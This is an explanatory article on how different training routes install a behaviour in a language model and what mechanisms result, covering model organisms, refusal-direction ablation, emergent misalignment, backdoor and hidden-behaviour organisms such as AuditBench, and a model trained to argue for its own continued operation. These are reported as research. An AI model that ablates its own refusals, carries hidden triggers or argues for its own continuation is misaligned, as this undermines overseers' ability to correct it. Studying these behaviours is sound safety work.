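# How the Way a Behaviour Is Trained into a Language Model Shapes the Mechanism Behind It

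## What does it mean to install one behaviour by different routes?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, then train it further on much smaller datasets so that it answers questions, refuses certain requests or writes in a certain style. Several methods of further training can produce the same visible change in behaviour, but researchers cannot tell by reading the model's answers whether these methods also produce the same change inside the network.

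One example is a preference for Italian food. When a user asks what to cook for six guests, the trained model suggests risotto or lasagne more often than it did before training. Its answers on other subjects don't change.

Researchers could install a preference for Italian food in five ways. Synthetic-document fine-tuning trains the model on documents, such as a news article that mentions in passing that a certain AI assistant tends to recommend Italian dishes. Demonstration fine-tuning trains it on chat transcripts in which the assistant recommends them. Preference training, often done with direct preference optimisation (DPO), takes pairs of answers to the same question, one that recommends risotto and one that doesn't, and raises the probability of the risotto answer relative to the other. Reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers and rewards those that favour Italian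 food, which makes such answers more likely. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state while it runs, without any training. Each of these methods is a route, and the mechanism is the set of internal features and computations that end up causing the preference.

Most of this example comes from *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), which used documents, chats and answer pairs to train this preference into two small language models, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The reward and the steering vector are hypothetical additions. The documents were machine-written news articles, advertisements and résumés that conveyed the preference indirectly. In the answer pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned Italian food, and the chats reused the questions and preferred answers from those pairs. The effect was modest. On 435 food prompts,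 a judging model found the preference in about 3 per cent of answers before training and in 9 to 15 per cent afterwards. These percentages are expression rates, meaning the share of relevant prompts on which a model shows the installed behaviour.

### What model organisms are for

Researchers call a model with a deliberately installed behaviour a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study. Because they know what they installed, they can check whether a tool for finding hidden behaviours finds it. *Three types of model organism*, a forum post, distinguishes organisms that stress-test safety techniques on an especially hard case, organisms that show how a realistic training process could go wrong, and organisms that recreate a worrying system so that researchers can learn how it would act. For the third type, the post recommends building several organisms by independent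 methods. If they all develop the same tendencies, a real system is more likely to have them too.

But nobody chooses the route by which an unplanned behaviour arises. If the mechanism depends on the route, a tool that works on a model organism trained on documents may fail on a model that acquired the behaviour unplanned. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, point out that tests of interpretability tools (methods for working out what happens inside a network) assume that organisms resemble deployed models closely enough for the results to carry over. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, doubt that this assumption holds for organisms trained only on data about one narrow subject.

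### Activations, directions and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Each layer includes attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, has 48 layers and a residual stream of 5,120 numbers per token.

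Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay the same from one text to the next. Activations, which include the residual stream, are the numbers that the network computes for a particular text. The four training routes change the weights, which in turn changes the activations. Steering changes the activations directly, without changing the weights.

A direction in activation space can represent a concept. The further an activation lies along the direction, the more strongly the concept is present. *Talking Heads* found that models write features into small subspaces of the residual stream, from which later layers read them. Researchers usually find a direction by subtraction. For refusal, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the difference between the average activations on prompts that the model should decline and those on harmless prompts.

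Many of the experiments on trained behaviours also use LoRA, a fine-tuning method introduced by Hu and colleagues (2021). It freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W, the fine-tuned network uses W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices whose product has low rank. If W has 5,120 rows and columns, it holds about 26 million numbers, while B and A together hold about 330,000 at rank 32. This restricts how training can change the network. If one training route uses LoRA and another uses full fine-tuning, a difference between the resulting models could therefore come from the route or from the restriction. Szablewski and colleagues did not use LoRA.

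### One behaviour, several possible mechanisms

If training has raised the expression rate, quite different mechanisms could explain the increase. The network may have acquired a general disposition that makes everything Italian more probable, with food being the only topic tested. It may have acquired a rule with a trigger, so that an internal signal for "this is about food" activates a signal for Italian dishes. It may now write as a character, perhaps an Italian cook, who would recommend Italian dishes. Or it may have stored a claim about itself, that this assistant prefers Italian food, and the recommendations follow from that claim as other answers follow from other stored facts.

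Some of these possibilities would produce different behaviour. A general disposition should also affect the holidays a model plans. A role should bring the character's other traits with it. A stored claim should appear when a user asks the model about its own tastes. To distinguish a triggered rule from an output that appears everywhere, Wang and colleagues measure the behaviour on prompts with the trigger and on prompts with the trigger removed. Szablewski and colleagues ran a related check on 1,000 general prompts, and their Italian-food models showed the preference in at most 1 per cent of answers. That counts against a strong general disposition, though the judge checked only for Italian food and would have missed a new preference for holidays in Tuscany.

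Causal evidence that a role can drive behaviour comes from a different case, emergent misalignment. This is broad misbehaviour that appears after a model is trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice. One explanation is that the bad examples shift the network's representation of who is speaking, so it answers every question as a reckless speaker would. A rival explanation is that training pushes the network in directions that serve the narrow task, and some of them happen to affect unrelated behaviour.

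*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested these accounts on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before fine-tuning the model on bad data, Nadaf fed it identical answers under two instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Since the words were the same, the difference in activations reflected the supposed speaker, and Nadaf used it to find a small set of directions, called a persona subspace. Blocking that subspace throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. Adding the persona subspace to the model before fine-tuning produced misaligned answers at rates of up to 45.4 per cent. This is good evidence for the role account in one model, but blocking the subspace also abolished the narrow behaviour that the training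 was meant to teach, so it may have stopped the model from learning much of anything from the bad data.

Networks trained on the same data can learn different mechanisms. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 gives 2. Slight changes in settings or in the random starting weights led some networks to learn a known algorithm and others to learn one that nobody had described before. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, counted the smallest set of components that carries the answer to a task. Thirty small recurrent networks all reached perfect accuracy, but ten needed two components, nineteen needed three and one needed four. Language models with the GPT-2 small architecture that differed only in their random seed reached nearly equal accuracy,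 but some needed two attention heads and others needed three.

So a difference between a document-trained model and a chat-trained one means little until we know how much two chat-trained models differ from each other. That baseline may be lower for model organisms than for these networks, which started from different random weights, because organisms usually start from the same finished model and training can build on what is already there. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) collects earlier findings on how fine-tuning changes a model. In one case it strengthened an existing circuit, in another it added a thin layer around existing abilities, and in a third, which used DPO, it bypassed an ability without removing it. All three changes could produce similar behaviour.

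### Reading a direction and removing it

The simplest way to look inside a model is with a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from the model's activations. If a probe can predict an upcoming Italian recommendation from the residual stream, the information is there, but the network may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the probe may pick up something that merely correlates with the property, that later layers may ignore the information, and that a sufficiently powerful probe can succeed by fitting noise. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore treats probes as a source of hypotheses that need a causal test.

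A second tool also needs the model from before training. It runs the same text through both models and computes the activation difference δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(base), where h is the residual stream at a given layer and token. Minder and colleagues averaged δ over 10,000 ordinary web texts and found that it often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, although the texts were unrelated to it. To compare two routes, one could compute δ for each model and check whether the two vectors point the same way. But δ includes everything that training changed, so the vectors can differ even if both models recommend lasagne for the same internal reason. For example, a model fine-tuned on news articles may carry a trace of journalistic style that a model fine-tuned on chats lacks.

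Causal tests intervene and watch the behaviour. To remove a direction v of length 1 from an activation h, compute

h' = h − (h·v)v

The dot product h·v measures how far h extends along v, and the formula subtracts that much of v from h. With h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 2, so h' = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The new vector has a dot product of zero with v, and the part of h at right angles to v is unchanged. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) applied this operation, called ablation, at every layer and every token of several chat models, and the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction instead made them refuse harmless ones. Together, these results show that refusal needed the direction and that adding it was enough to cause refusal.

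### The cross-test

Researchers can use ablation to compare routes by removing a direction found in one model from another. They first find the direction that carries the preference in model A and confirm that removing it lowers A's expression rate. Then they remove the same direction from model B, which acquired the preference by another route. If B loses the preference too, both models depend on that direction. The two models must share a starting point, because the coordinates of unrelated networks do not correspond.

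Imagine four models, one for each training route, all with an expression rate of 12 per cent and all made from a base model with a rate of 3 per cent. The tables below are hypothetical, and every number in them is invented. Each cell gives the expression rate after the removal. If the four routes left a shared mechanism, the results might look like this:

| Direction found in | Removed from documents model | Removed from demonstrations model | Removed from preference model | Removed from reinforcement model |
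|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents model | 3% | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| Demonstrations model | 4% | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| Preference model | 5% | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| Reinforcement model | 4% | 4% | 3% | 3% |

If each route left its own mechanism, only the diagonal would drop:

| Direction found in | Removed from documents model | Removed from demonstrations model | Removed from preference model | Removed from reinforcement model |
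|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents model | 3% | 12% | 11% | 12% |
| Demonstrations model | 12% | 3% | 12% | 11% |
| Preference model | 11% | 12% | 3% | 12% |
| Reinforcement model | 12% | 11% | 12% | 3% |

We could add a steering vector as a fifth row. Real results would probably fall between these extremes, and a mixed pattern, where the documents model differs from the other three and those three are interchangeable, would be at least as interesting as either extreme.

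Partial overlap is hard to detect. If the directions in A and B have a cosine similarity of c, removing A's direction from an activation that points along B's leaves a fraction 1 − c² of the original signal. Two directions with a cosine of 0.5 are much more similar than chance, since random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions have a cosine close to zero, but three-quarters of B's signal would still survive. Noise makes detection harder still when the behaviour is weak. With 435 prompts and one answer to each, a fall in its rate from 12 to 7.5 per cent is only a little more than two standard errors.

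The test can also succeed merely because the direction from model A encodes Italian food. Removing that direction would stop any model from recommending risotto, whatever computation led to the recommendation. One control is to ask the altered model directly for a risotto recipe. Another is to remove random directions and check that the preference survives.

The study closest to a real cross-test is on emergent misalignment. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. Earlier work had found similar misalignment directions in separately trained models and used them to suppress misbehaviour across models. Haseeb and Tahir asked whether the same attention heads were responsible. A shared direction does not guarantee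 this, because different heads can write to the same direction.

They ranked 368 heads in each model, and three heads were in the top five for all three models. Replacing each model's top five with their counterparts from the base model cut misaligned answers from 38.9 to 22.9 per cent in the medical model, from 50.7 to 12.5 in the financial one and from 41.7 to 11.1 in the sports one. They then transplanted the three shared heads' outputs from one model into another, which restored between 59 and 119 per cent of the effect that the receiving model's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers. These figures come from nine prompts. The experiment shows that a cross-test is feasible, but it compares topics rather than routes, because all three models learned from demonstrations with the same LoRA settings.

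### Why the expression rates have to match first

Suppose the model trained on documents recommends Italian food in 30 per cent of its answers and the model trained on demonstrations does so in 10 per cent, and a probe or an activation difference reveals the preference only in the first model. Training may simply have pushed that model further along the same direction, and a longer vector is easier to distinguish from noise. A stronger behaviour is easier to find whatever its mechanism, so this result wouldn't show that documents leave a more legible mechanism.

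Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the amount of data and the learning rate (the size of each training step) until the models within a family showed their behaviour at similar rates. To reach similar rates, the OLMo models that saw only Italian-food data were trained on 224 documents, 1,632 chats or 2,560 answer pairs, at different learning rates. Any remaining difference between such models could come from the route, or from the amount of data and the learning rate. The match is also rough, with rates of the behaviour ranging from 9.2 to 14.5 per cent across all the Italian-food versions of OLMo.

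Two models can show a behaviour at the same rate and still differ in other ways. Wang and colleagues compare two model organisms with the same false beliefs about baking cakes, both with a rate of about 71 per cent. One answered ordinary questions normally, but the other kept repeating itself.

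## What does each kind of training push the model to change?

All four training routes change a network's weights in the same way. An algorithm computes a number called the loss, works out how a small change to each weight would affect it, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The routes differ in how they define the loss and where the text comes from. This comparison leaves out activation steering because it has no loss.

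To choose the next token, a network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by giving a token with logit z the probability e^z divided by the sum of e^z over all tokens. We can compare the kinds of training by which logits each one raises or lowers, and how strongly.

### The four objectives

Document training uses the same loss as the model's original training. For a text made of the tokens x₁ to x_T, it is

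L = −Σₜ log π(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

where π is the probability that the model gives a token after reading the tokens before it. Every token counts equally. An article that mentions an assistant's taste for lasagne therefore also trains the model on the headline, the quotations and the journalist's turns of phrase.

Demonstration fine-tuning multiplies each term by a mask mₜ, which is 1 for the assistant's tokens and 0 for the user's:

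L = −Σₜ mₜ log π(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

The model still reads the question, but only its predictions of the answer affect the loss.

Direct preference optimisation needs a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. Its loss is

L = −log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x) ] )

Here π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, β is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, which can happen even if both become less likely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images as well as text, writes the gradient on the logits as the preferred answer's part minus the rejected answer's part, all multiplied by β(1 − a). Here a is the value of σ, so the gradient shrinks once the model separates the pair well.

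Reinforcement learning has no fixed text. The model writes answers, a reward function r scores them, and training maximises

J = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is an average over the model's own answers. The KL divergence measures how far the distribution of those answers has moved from the starting model's, so the second term is a penalty for drifting. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, give this as a simplified version of the common algorithms, although they set β to zero in their own experiments. The reward term, known as the policy gradient, moves the weights along

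E[ (r(x, y) − r̄) ∇ log π(y|x) ]

where r̄ is the average reward on that prompt and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The difference r − r̄ is called the advantage. A demonstration also moves the weights along ∇ log π(y|x), with y taken from the dataset. Reinforcement learning is thus a lot like demonstration training on the model's own answers, with each answer weighted by how far it beat the average.

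### One prompt with three answers

Suppose a user asks what to cook for six guests and the model has three possible answers: curry (A) with probability 0.7, risotto (B) with 0.2 and lasagne (C) with 0.1. Risotto and lasagne both show the preference for Italian food. For simplicity, we treat each answer as a single token.

Training on one demonstration of lasagne pushes each logit by its target probability minus its current probability. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) derives this formula from the loss. The target is 1 for lasagne and 0 for the other two options, so the pushes are −0.7 and −0.2 on those two and +0.9 on lasagne. Risotto is pushed down even though it is just as Italian as lasagne.

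If both Italian dishes now get a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.3, so the advantages are −0.3 for curry and +0.7 for each Italian dish. The expected push on each logit is the advantage times the probability that the model samples that answer, which gives −0.21 for curry, +0.14 for risotto and +0.07 for lasagne. Risotto gets twice the push that lasagne gets only because the model already suggested it twice as often.

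For a preference pair with lasagne preferred to curry, the push is proportional to (−1, 0, +1), with −1 for curry, 0 for risotto and +1 for lasagne. The table shows the result of one step of size 1 along each push, with β set to 1 for the preference pair.

| | Curry | Risotto | Lasagne | Risotto ÷ lasagne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| Push from one demonstration of lasagne | −0.70 | −0.20 | +0.90 | |
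| Probabilities afterwards | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.7 |
| Push from preferring lasagne to curry | −0.50 | 0 | +0.50 | |
| Probabilities afterwards | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 1.2 |
| Expected push from reward | −0.21 | +0.14 | +0.07 | |
| Probabilities afterwards | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 2.1 |

The last column matters most because the total amount of change depends on a step size that researchers choose. Training on demonstrations teaches the model whichever version of the behaviour is in the data, whereas reinforcement learning favours the version the model was already more likely to produce.

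Real answers contain many tokens, so the preferred and rejected answers in preference training soon diverge. Their pushes then apply in different contexts and no longer cancel as neatly as they do in this example. Pushing down lasagne alone would give (+0.7, +0.2, −0.9), with most of the gain going to curry, which was already the most likely answer. Researchers call this the squeezing effect. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) models it as ordinary training with a negative step size. Rejecting an answer that the model rarely gave can therefore strengthen its existing habits, including ones unrelated to Italian food.

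### The likelier version pulls ahead

With reinforcement learning, risotto's small advantage compounds, because a larger push makes it more common and the more common answer gets a larger push next time. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) proved in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that when two options share the highest reward, the ratio of the likelier to the less likely keeps rising. The proof assumes very small steps along the exact gradient and no drift penalty. Under those assumptions, risotto leads lasagne by about 5 to 1 when 90 per cent of answers are Italian, and by about 14 to 1 when 99 per cent are.

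The drift penalty removes the compounding if training reaches the optimum. The best policy under the penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β). Risotto and lasagne earn the same reward, so both get the same multiplier and stay at 2 to 1. If β is set so that 90 per cent of answers are Italian, 60 per cent are risotto and 30 per cent lasagne, compared with about 75 and 15 when training without the penalty reaches the same total. Lasagne doesn't catch up in either case, whereas demonstrations of both dishes in equal numbers would bring them level. Nguyen and colleagues saw this contrast in a simulation with 50 possible answers.

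Chance in sampling can also affect what the model learns. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* simulated training with small batches, starting from a model that was equally likely to give either of two equally rewarded answers. Many runs still drifted towards one answer, depending on which happened to come up in the first few steps. Two reinforcement-learning runs on the same model could therefore end with different versions of a behaviour. Geodesic cautions that its toy models don't prove that language models behave this way.

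There is some evidence that reinforcement learning pushes a model towards answers that were already probable before training. Nguyen and colleagues trained maths models with reinforcement learning and found that the answers sampled during training became steadily more probable under the starting model. Qwen2.5-Math models can reason in prose or by writing code, and prose gradually displaced code, even on a test set where code had been more accurate at the start. Prose was more accurate on the training problems, however, so the shift may partly reflect higher rewards. Training also reduced the share of problems on the same test set that the 7-billion-parameter model could solve within 256 attempts, from 66.9 to 60.7 per cent, even though its average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 11.6 to 29.4 per cent.

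### Documents put no target on the answer

A document does not directly train the model to give any of the three answers in the example. Training on a news article about an assistant that recommends lasagne raises the probability of the article's words in the article's context. The user's question about six guests never appears, and no loss is computed on the reply.

The reply can change only because the same weights produce both texts. Nguyen and colleagues derive a formula for this kind of spillover in reinforcement learning. With the advantage set to 1, it applies to training on fixed text as well. After a small step of size η on text y in context x, the change in another answer y′ to another prompt x′ is approximately

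Δ log π(y′|x′) ≈ η ∇ log π(y|x) · ∇ log π(y′|x′)

The dot product is large if the weights that help to predict the article also help to produce the reply. If the two texts depend on different weights, training on the article doesn't change the reply. The article will make the model recommend lasagne only if the network uses what it learned from reading about the assistant when it answers as the assistant.

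Documents can nevertheless install a behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery. They trained one set of models on 6,000 chat transcripts, half of them showing the behaviour, and computed the loss only on the assistant's messages. They trained another set on 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. Both sets displayed the behaviours more strongly than Llama 3.3 had before this training. During testing, a system prompt told each model that it was PRISM-4 but didn't name the behaviour. These results fit an explanation in which the network stores a claim about PRISM-4 and applies it to itself.

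### What this predicts about mechanisms

If the training objective alone determined the mechanism, each kind of training should leave a different one. Training on documents should leave a stored claim that the model acts on. Training on demonstrations should leave whatever reproduces the answers in the dataset, including the wording and manner of the people who wrote them. Preference training should strengthen whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones, including length or cheerfulness if the preferred answers tend to be longer or more cheerful. Reinforcement learning should strengthen whatever computation already produced the behaviour occasionally.

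Some behavioural results agree with the last of these. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning on the model's own samples tends towards the solution closest to the starting model, measured by KL divergence on the new task, while demonstration training can end up arbitrarily far away. Rajani, Gema and colleagues conclude in *Scalpel vs. Hammer* that reinforcement learning amplifies existing capabilities and supervised training replaces them. But a small change in the distribution of answers doesn't guarantee a small change in the network.

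The three routes may overlap more than the three-answer example suggests, because the example treats risotto and lasagne as unrelated. A real network probably has an internal feature for Italian food that raises both. The push on that feature is the sum of the pushes on the two dishes: +0.7 from the demonstration, +0.5 from the preference pair and +0.21 from the reward. All three routes therefore strengthen it, and they differ only in how they change lasagne relative to risotto. Similarly, Nadaf's experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that fine-tuning can draw on a persona the model already represents, and several routes might draw on the same one.

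So we can predict from the objectives that some changes will be shared across training routes and others will be specific to each route, but not how large each part will be. We test this prediction in later sections by comparing trained models.

### Reinforcement learning needs something to reward

Because the reward push includes the factor π(y), training rarely reinforces answers the model rarely gives. If the model suggests Italian food once in 10,000 answers and training samples eight answers per prompt, only about one prompt in 1,250 will yield an Italian answer. On the other prompts, all eight answers earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the behaviour gets no push. If the probability were exactly zero, no amount of this training would produce the behaviour.

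Developers therefore usually make the behaviour more common first. They can fine-tune on demonstrations, or collect answers under a system prompt that asks for the behaviour. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses the general strategy of sampling from a modified policy that succeeds more often. Its experiments with Qwen3-1.7B on hard maths problems suggest that this helps most when the starting model's rare successes are concentrated on a few problems, because ordinary reinforcement learning collapses towards them. nrehiew notes in *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* that most open models go through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, partly because reinforcement learning would be too inefficient without it.

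This complicates any comparison between routes, because a model organism made with reinforcement learning may have got its mechanism from the earlier demonstrations. Barzdukas and colleagues built an extreme case with Gemma 3 1B. They fine-tuned it on 1,500 transcripts in which it answered multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. After this stage the model used each name about half the time. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers to A questions but never rewarded a name, and the model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A questions rose from 40 to 63 per cent. On B questions, which were identical apart from the label, its accuracy fell from 40 per cent to zero.

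The reward never applied to the B questions. The refusals were part of the Alice character, which the model had learned from the demonstrations. The researchers designed this model to have two cleanly separated characters, so the result shows that this can happen, but not that it is typical. Still, a researcher who saw only the second stage might think reinforcement learning had created the refusal mechanism, when it had only selected one that already existed.

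### Who writes the training text

On-policy text is what the current version of the model has just written. Reinforcement learning generates new on-policy text every round, while preference training normally reuses a fixed set of pairs. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) draws this contrast between DPO and a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Off-model text comes from a different model. Text can be off-policy without being off-model. For example, a model might write answers under an instruction to talk like a pirate, then train on them without the instruction.

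Part of what looks like an effect of the training objective may come from whether the model trains on text it generated itself. nrehiew trained one model with demonstrations and another with reinforcement learning to fix bugs while changing as little code as possible. On a measure of unnecessary rewriting, where lower is better, the demonstration model scored 0.450 and the reinforcement model 0.063. nrehiew then used each model as the teacher for a new student, which learned to match the teacher's token probabilities on answers the student had generated. The students scored 0.059 and 0.055, so even the demonstration model's student did about as well as the reinforcement model. This is one task in one blog post, but it suggests that training on the model's own (on-policy) text matters a good deal whatever the loss.

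A more controlled experiment kept the loss fixed and varied which model wrote the final training answers. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B to show concern for animal welfare or, separately, to argue for its own continued operation. GPT-4.1 wrote a first answer to each prompt. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5-4B then each rewrote the same first answers to bring out the reasons behind them, which produced two versions of the training data. For both versions, the loss covered only the assistant's tokens.

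GPT-4.1's rewrites produced a stronger trait than the student model's own rewrites in both cases, but they also lowered its accuracy more on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The student scored between 72.7 and 74.2 per cent before training. After training on its own rewrites, it scored 67.2 per cent in the animal-welfare version and 68.9 in the self-preservation version. After training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or a stronger model, Sonnet-5, it scored between 57.1 and 60.4. With rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model from the student's own family, it scored 67.5 and 69.4, about the same as with its own, so the writer's capability doesn't explain the loss of accuracy.

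The evidence on accuracy is fairly good, because each figure averages three training runs and repeating the comparison between GPT-4.1's rewrites and the student's gave the same result. The evidence on trait strength is harder to interpret. GPT-4.1 may have stated the reasons more forcefully, in which case the trait became stronger mainly because of the text's content, not its foreign style.

Training a model on another model's answers can damage its performance on science and maths questions. In *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, Prasanna, Xu and colleagues (2026) attribute this to an unfamiliar reasoning style. They trained several models on other models' answers to everyday chat prompts. Scores on multiple-choice questions and instruction-following mostly held up, but some models did much worse on maths that needs long reasoning. Qwen models trained on Llama's answers, for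 instance, stopped laying out their working in their usual format. A small amount of training on chat answers the model had written before the change usually restored most of the lost performance, although those answers had nothing to do with the maths tests. Starting a solution with some of the original model's text also helped. This quick recovery suggests that the models still had the ability.

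In de la Fuente and Conmy's experiment, rewrites did more damage the less probable they were under the student model. But Prasanna and colleagues found only a weak relation between probability and damage across many pairs of models, and lists of numbers did less damage than chat answers even though they were harder for the student to predict. These results could both hold if the damage comes from unfamiliar style, which improbable prose usually has and improbable numbers don't. However, de la Fuente and Conmy compared only a few writers, so their data can't separate the effect of style from that of probability. Their maths results also fit the style explanation poorly, because both kinds of rewrite lowered accuracy by similar amounts.

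*Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) proposes instead that narrow training data makes the network merge features it used to keep separate. This could explain some of the accuracy lost with either writer, but it doesn't readily explain why the writer matters when the subject stays the same, or why a little unrelated text undoes the damage.

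de la Fuente and Conmy also tested the remedy in a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which they trained on answers written by Claude Opus. They mixed in 2,956 answers to generic prompts. With answers that Qwen3-32B had written itself, its GPQA accuracy was 71.7 per cent. With Sonnet's answers to the same prompts it was 38.9 per cent, and the model often failed to give a final answer at all. The trained behaviour stayed in place both times. This was a single run, but the gap is very large.

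The loss of general capabilities also depends on the learning rate. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* found that a smaller one avoids much of the loss with a comparable gain on the target task. A comparison of training methods therefore has to control for the learning rate, and also for who writes the training text. Claude wrote the transcripts in AuditBench, as is typical of demonstrations for model organisms, whereas in reinforcement learning the model being trained generates its own text. A difference between two such models could come from the objective, the writer or both.

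## Can a trained behaviour amount to a steering vector?

Fine-tuning a model on chats about lasagne changes millions of weights, but the combined effect might be close to adding one fixed vector to the model's activations, as activation steering does. If that were true of every training route, we could compare their mechanisms just by comparing vectors.

### How steering works

To build a steering vector for the Italian-food preference, researchers run the model on two sets of prompts that differ as little as possible, for example questions about dinner with and without an instruction to recommend Italian dishes. They record the residual stream at one layer, average it over each set and subtract:

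v = mean(h with the instruction) − mean(h without it)

They then drop the instruction, ask a new question and add a multiple of v at a chosen layer while the model answers:

h′ = h + αv

If the two averages are (3, 1) and (1, 2), then v = (2, −1). With α = 0.5, an activation of (0, 4) becomes (1, 3.5). A larger α steers the model more strongly towards Italian food, and a negative α steers it away.

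Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used a standard steering method called contrastive activation addition, which pairs each question with two opposed answers and reads the activations at the token that carries the answer. Raj scanned every layer with the strength α set to 1 and −1, then tried nine strengths at the layers around the most responsive one. The residual stream differs in size from layer to layer, so the same α can be a small change in one layer and a large change in another. Raj therefore also reports the length of the added vector relative to the typical activation.

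The text that supplies the activations also matters a good deal. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) varied only this text across three models. Vectors read from the last token of a prompt that asks for the behaviour worked 47.6 per cent of the time on average, compared with 19.8 per cent for vectors averaged over answers that already show the behaviour. The useful signal seems to lie in the state just before the model answers. A vector averaged over finished risotto recommendations may mostly reflect that the text mentions risotto.

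### A constant vector is a change of bias

A layer's contribution to the residual stream ends with a multiplication by a weight matrix W, sometimes followed by the addition of a fixed vector c, called a bias. If m stands for the numbers that W multiplies, the layer's output is h + Wm + c. Steering after that layer gives

h + Wm + c + αv = h + Wm + (c + αv)

Adding αv at every token is therefore the same as changing the bias from c to c + αv. If a model has no bias, steering adds one. *Why Steering Works* (2026) uses this to put the methods into a single formula, in which LoRA changes the matrix, steering changes only the bias, and ordinary fine-tuning of a layer can change both. The equivalence fails if researchers steer only some tokens, as they often do, because a bias acts on every token.

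A change to the matrix can do something a bias can't, which is to respond to the input. The smallest possible LoRA update has rank one, so the matrix B has a single column b and the matrix A a single row a. For an input x, the update adds

b(a·x)

The vector b sets the direction of the push, and a·x sets its strength at each token. If a·x is 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9 on three successive tokens, the update is nearly a steering vector, because adding 2b at every token reproduces its effect to within 6 per cent.

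Now suppose a·x is 0, 4.0 and 0.1 for the three tokens, and the middle token is "dinner". The update is now a conditional rule that adds b when the text turns to food and does almost nothing otherwise. No constant vector reproduces it. The closest is the average, 1.37b, which adds about a third of the right amount at "dinner" and too much at the other two tokens.

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) points out that fine-tuning a layer's weights changes only what the layer adds to the residual stream, whereas steering after the layer acts on the whole stream. Each method can therefore express functions that the other cannot, and training both together worked better than training either alone.

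### Fine-tuning that reduces to a vector

Some fine-tuning does turn out to resemble the constant case. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied models that apply what they learned from scattered training examples to questions of quite another kind. They trained Gemma 3 12B on four tasks from earlier work:

- In the risk task, the model always picks the risky option (or always the safe one) in made-up scenarios, and the test is whether it then describes itself as risky or safe.
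- In the backdoor task, it picks the risky option only when a trigger is present, and the test is whether it reports having a trigger.
- In the locations task, it learns distances and directions from "City 12345" to other cities, and the test is whether it can name the city.
- In the functions task, it learns outputs of a Python function with a meaningless name, and the test is whether it can describe the function.

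The researchers trained a rank-64 LoRA update on a single layer and recorded the vector it added at each of 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. For each task they plotted, almost all of these vectors lay along a single line, so the update used only about one of its 64 available dimensions. The plots did not include the backdoor task.

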